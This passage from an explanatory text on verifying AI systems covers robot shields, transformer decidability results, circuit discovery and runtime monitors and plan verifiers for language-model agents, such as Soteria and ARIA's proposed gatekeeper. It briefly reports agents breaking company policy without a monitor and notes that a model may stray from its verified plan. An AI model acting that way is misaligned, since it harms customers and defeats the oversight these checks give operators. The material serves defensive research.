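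Limiting both the number and size of the trees makes a forest easier to check. Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, so a simple checker can go through all combinations of leaves, discard the contradictory ones and count the votes for the rest. Five trees with eight leaves each have 32,768 combinations, but 101 trees with 64 leaves each have about 10^182, so a forest of that size needs something like the large-spread rule.

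### A warehouse robot designed for its proofs

An engineer can also choose several parameters at once, and for the warehouse robot, the battery is a good place to start. If the engineer rounds up the battery drain of every move, the recorded total is never below the true one, so a route that stays within the battery limit on record also does so in reality. Rounding up to whole percentage points could overstate the drain by almost 60 points over 60 moves, while rounding up to quarter points overstates it by less than 15 and gives 400 battery levels. With 40 zones, 20 damage levels and two load states, the robot then has 640,000 states.

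A third budget with 100 levels, say for noise, would raise this to 64 million. The engineer can avoid that by turning the noise limit into a rule about single moves, such as no fast driving next to the offices, because such a rule needs no running total.

The shield for this robot has 2.56 million entries and takes up 320 kilobytes. It keeps the robot within both budgets on runs of any length, but it doesn't plan deliveries. Planning for 20 parcels at once isn't feasible, so the engineer limits each trip to five, which means more trips. This limit multiplies the number of states by 32, to about 20 million, and backward induction over 60 moves then takes about ten billion updates.

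The speed controller keeps its four inputs and 20 hidden units, so even the crudest method can verify it in about 17 minutes per constraint. Besides the speed limit near obstacles, the engineer should verify a top speed for all readings, because the table of battery drain comes from test drives at certain speeds. If the controller could exceed those speeds, the table might understate the drain, and the battery proof would then rely on a false premise.

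| Design choice | What it guarantees | What it costs | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain rounded up to quarter points | the battery never runs out away from a charger | up to 15 points of charge per 60 moves | whether a cold or ageing battery drains faster than the table says |
| Only two budgets | damage and battery use both stay within their limits | no limit on other totals | noise, wear and anything else that builds up |
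| A map of 40 zones | the shield covers every run, however long | some safe detours that a finer map would allow | a pallet blocking the only way to the charger |
| Four inputs and 20 hidden units | the speed stays below the limit for every reading of a near obstacle | less skilful driving than with a camera | an obstacle that the sensor misses |

Vision remains difficult to verify even when the controller is low-dimensional. If a large neural network estimated the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images, the proof about the controller would still hold, but the robot could drive into someone because the estimate was wrong. A laser rangefinder has fewer ways to fail, and engineers can measure its errors and add them to X.

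### Language models have large parameters

Language models lack almost every structural feature that makes networks easier to verify. GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published in 2020, has 96 layers and represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 12,288 numbers, so a prompt of 2,048 tokens becomes about 25 million numbers. It also has about 4.7 million hidden units per token. These units use a smooth function instead of max(0, z), so a checker cannot simply split each one into an on case and an off case.

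GPT-3 is a transformer, a network whose attention layers let each position in a text use information from other positions. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) cites only a few works on verifying transformers, all about robustness. The winning tool in the 2026 verification competition left many questions unanswered even on small vision transformers.

The basic theoretical question is whether any input makes a given transformer produce a given answer, such as whether a filter ever accepts a message that contains a password. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that no algorithm can always decide this for transformers with exact arithmetic and inputs of any length. This holds even if the number of bits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

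Either of two restrictions makes the problem decidable. The first is to limit the input to at most n tokens. The problem is then NP-complete as long as n is not much larger than the description of the problem, because a suitable input is a short certificate. If n is given in binary, a suitable input may be too long to serve as a short certificate, and the problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete. The second restriction is to store every number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is then decidable for inputs of any length, but still NEXPTIME-hard.

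*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies fixed-precision transformers in which each attention head picks out exactly one position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. The difficulty comes from how much a small transformer can check. Suppose the input is a list of cells, each labelled with a ten-bit address. Attention can find the cell with a matching address, so a small transformer can check that all 1,024 cells are present and consistent with each other. If each cell holds one binary digit, the cells form a counter with 2^1024 possible values. The transformer can reject any input that doesn't include every step of the count, so the shortest input it accepts may be far too long to write down.

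Unlike most lower bounds in this field, these need no conjecture, because the hierarchy theorems imply that NEXPTIME-hard and EXPSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Real models have a maximum input length, however, so the NP-complete case is the closest to practice. Trying every input is infeasible there too, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10^23 five-token inputs.

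One approach is to replace the transformer with a simpler model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi et al., 2026) approximates a one-layer transformer by a finite automaton with a number on each transition. The method fills in a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. The table has 1,365 rows for four symbols and strings of up to five symbols, but 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of up to two tokens. The test of whether the automaton matches the transformer relies on samples, so it gives statistical confidence rather than a proof.

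### Finding the part that matters

Interpretability researchers hope to avoid analysing a whole network by finding the small part responsible for a behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons, and it is sufficient if it produces the network's answer on its own. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of the search for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, the ordinary layered networks that also form part of each transformer layer.

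Many versions of the problem of finding circuits in a network are NP-hard, even when the circuit only has to reproduce the network's answer for one given input. They remain W[1]-hard when the parameters include the network's depth, so unless FPT = W[1], making a network shallow does not make its circuits easy to find. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest size does not help in general either.

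A more modest goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is feasible. Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient circuit quasi-minimal if it has at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, even if it also contains neurons it doesn't need. Suppose we remove a network's neurons in a fixed order. The full network gives the right answer and the empty one does not, so at some point removing one more neuron changes the answer from right to wrong. Binary search can find such a point in a million neurons with about 20 tests.

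A researcher can use this to decide where to intervene on that input. A safety proof needs a circuit that matches the network on every input in X, and someone would still have to verify the circuit.

### Checking an agent's actions against a policy

An agent built on a language model can also have small structural parameters. It acts on other systems through tools, such as "look up a reservation" or "cancel a reservation", and the list of tools can be short. A checker can then examine each tool call before it takes effect, without analyzing the model.

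Without such a checker, there may be nothing to stop a forbidden call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that in two widely used tests of customer-service agents, some tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that breaks the company's policy. The policy is a document the model has been told to follow, so if the model overlooks a rule, the tool makes the forbidden change and reports no error.

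A monitor for a simple rule needs only a few states. The rule that the robot may not carry a parcel before visiting the inspection bay took an automaton with three states. Twenty-four such rules have up to 2.8 × 10^11 combinations of states, which is a problem for a checker that must cover all possible runs in advance. But a monitor follows only the actual run, so it stores one current state per rule and updates 24 states at each call. A rule about reservations needs a separate record for each reservation, but the work per call is still small.

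Several systems from 2026 build such monitors from written policies:

- Yu (2026), in *NOMOS*, turns a policy into a gate that allows or blocks each call within microseconds, without using a language model. It relies only on tool results and what the user has said, never on the agent's own claims.
- *interwhen* (2026) has a language model translate the policy into a formal specification and then write a checker in Lean, with a proof that the checker matches the specification. The proof does not cover the translation from ordinary language.
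- *Tether* (2026) checks the policy itself. Given an initial state and a description of bad states, a language model tries to write a Lean proof that no sequence of calls permitted by the policy can reach a bad state. The proof is by induction, so it covers sequences of any length.

A monitor can block a bad tool call, but it cannot enforce a rule that requires the agent to act later, such as reading every file back after writing it. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) handles such rules by verifying a plan before the agent starts. The model writes the plan as a small program whose states are linked by tool calls and conditions. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can never get stuck and that every path through it obeys the policy. If a check fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to eight times.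 A monitor also checks each call while the plan runs, since the model may depart from the plan.

In one example, an agent's plan for cancelling a flight is to look up the reservation, check that the customer booked it within the past 24 hours, and cancel it. The plan leaves out another check the policy requires, which is whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The verifier finds this omission before the agent calls any tool.

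He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks. The table compares its results for Claude Opus 4.6 with those of the best of four alternatives, one of which had no safeguards. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Formulas in the policy | Success, best alternative | Success, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
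| Airline bookings | 50 | 24 | 56% | 88% |
| Retail orders | 114 | 33 | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal | 43 | 41 | 11.6% | 18.6% |

None of the four models broke a rule, which is unsurprising because the monitor blocks every call that would break a formula and the experiment counts violations of the same formulas. When He and colleagues left out the monitor, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 13 times on the airline tasks with unverified plans and still did so ten times with verified ones. The large increase in successful tasks is more informative. A verified plan gives the agent another way forward when the monitor blocks a call, whereas an agent with only a monitor may be left stuck by its earlier actions.

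Keeping plans small also helped. Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures, and a larger plan can call one as if it were a tool. The verifier then needs only the sub-plan's stated requirements and results. With the library, the typical plan shrank from 11 states to eight, and 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without it. Planning adds to the cost. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without safeguards, because the system made a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Soteria was cheaper on the file and document tasks, which needed only one plan each.

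### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed a similar structure for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of ruling one out.

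Soteria fits this description on a small scale. Its world model is the list of what each tool requires and returns, its specification is the set of formulas, and its verifier is Dafny. The robot's world model is its map plus the tables of battery drain and damage.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. As first planned, one part would develop languages and tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would try the approach on practical problems such as running an electricity grid. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets another AI act only when there is a proof that the action is safe enough.

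Critics object that writing the proof is easier than modelling the world accurately. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, so a strong guarantee about the world would need a model more complete and accurate than anyone can build. For example, to prove that a DNA synthesiser never produces anything dangerous, one would need to know what every possible sequence could do in a human body. Proving that the machine rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens would be much easier, but the proof wouldn't cover unlisted pathogens.

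Soteria gives the critics some support even in a simple setting. He et al. had a language model draft the formulas, then checked them against the policy clause by clause. When they later audited the formulas, they still had to correct some and add missing ones. A verifier could not have found these errors, because it had only the faulty formulas to check against.

Supporters of the approach can reply that many useful world models are limited. An airline's booking system is software, so its designers can specify exactly what a cancellation does. This argument is good for agents that work only with databases, but it doesn't extend to an agent that also writes emails, since the effects of an email depend on its reader.

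Another reply is that a world model can be conservative instead of accurate. It can allow for more outcomes than are possible, like the abstraction behind a shield, so that any proof also covers the real ones. But a model this conservative can rule out everything useful. If the robot's model allows any passage to close at any moment, the robot can never leave its charger, because it might not get back. The robot can work only if someone assumes that certain passages stay open, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

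A system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup when they disagree. Soteria does something similar by aborting a run when a tool returns an impossible result. This works if the mismatch shows up before any harm and the system can stop safely, as a warehouse robot usually can but an aircraft in flight cannot.

Errors in a specification are easier to find when it is short. He and colleagues needed only a few hours for each set of tasks to read the policies and check the formulas, because the longest set had 41 formulas. *Tether* checks a longer policy against a few simpler requirements, which leaves people less to read closely. This can reveal rules that fail to prevent a known kind of harm, but it can't reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to write down.
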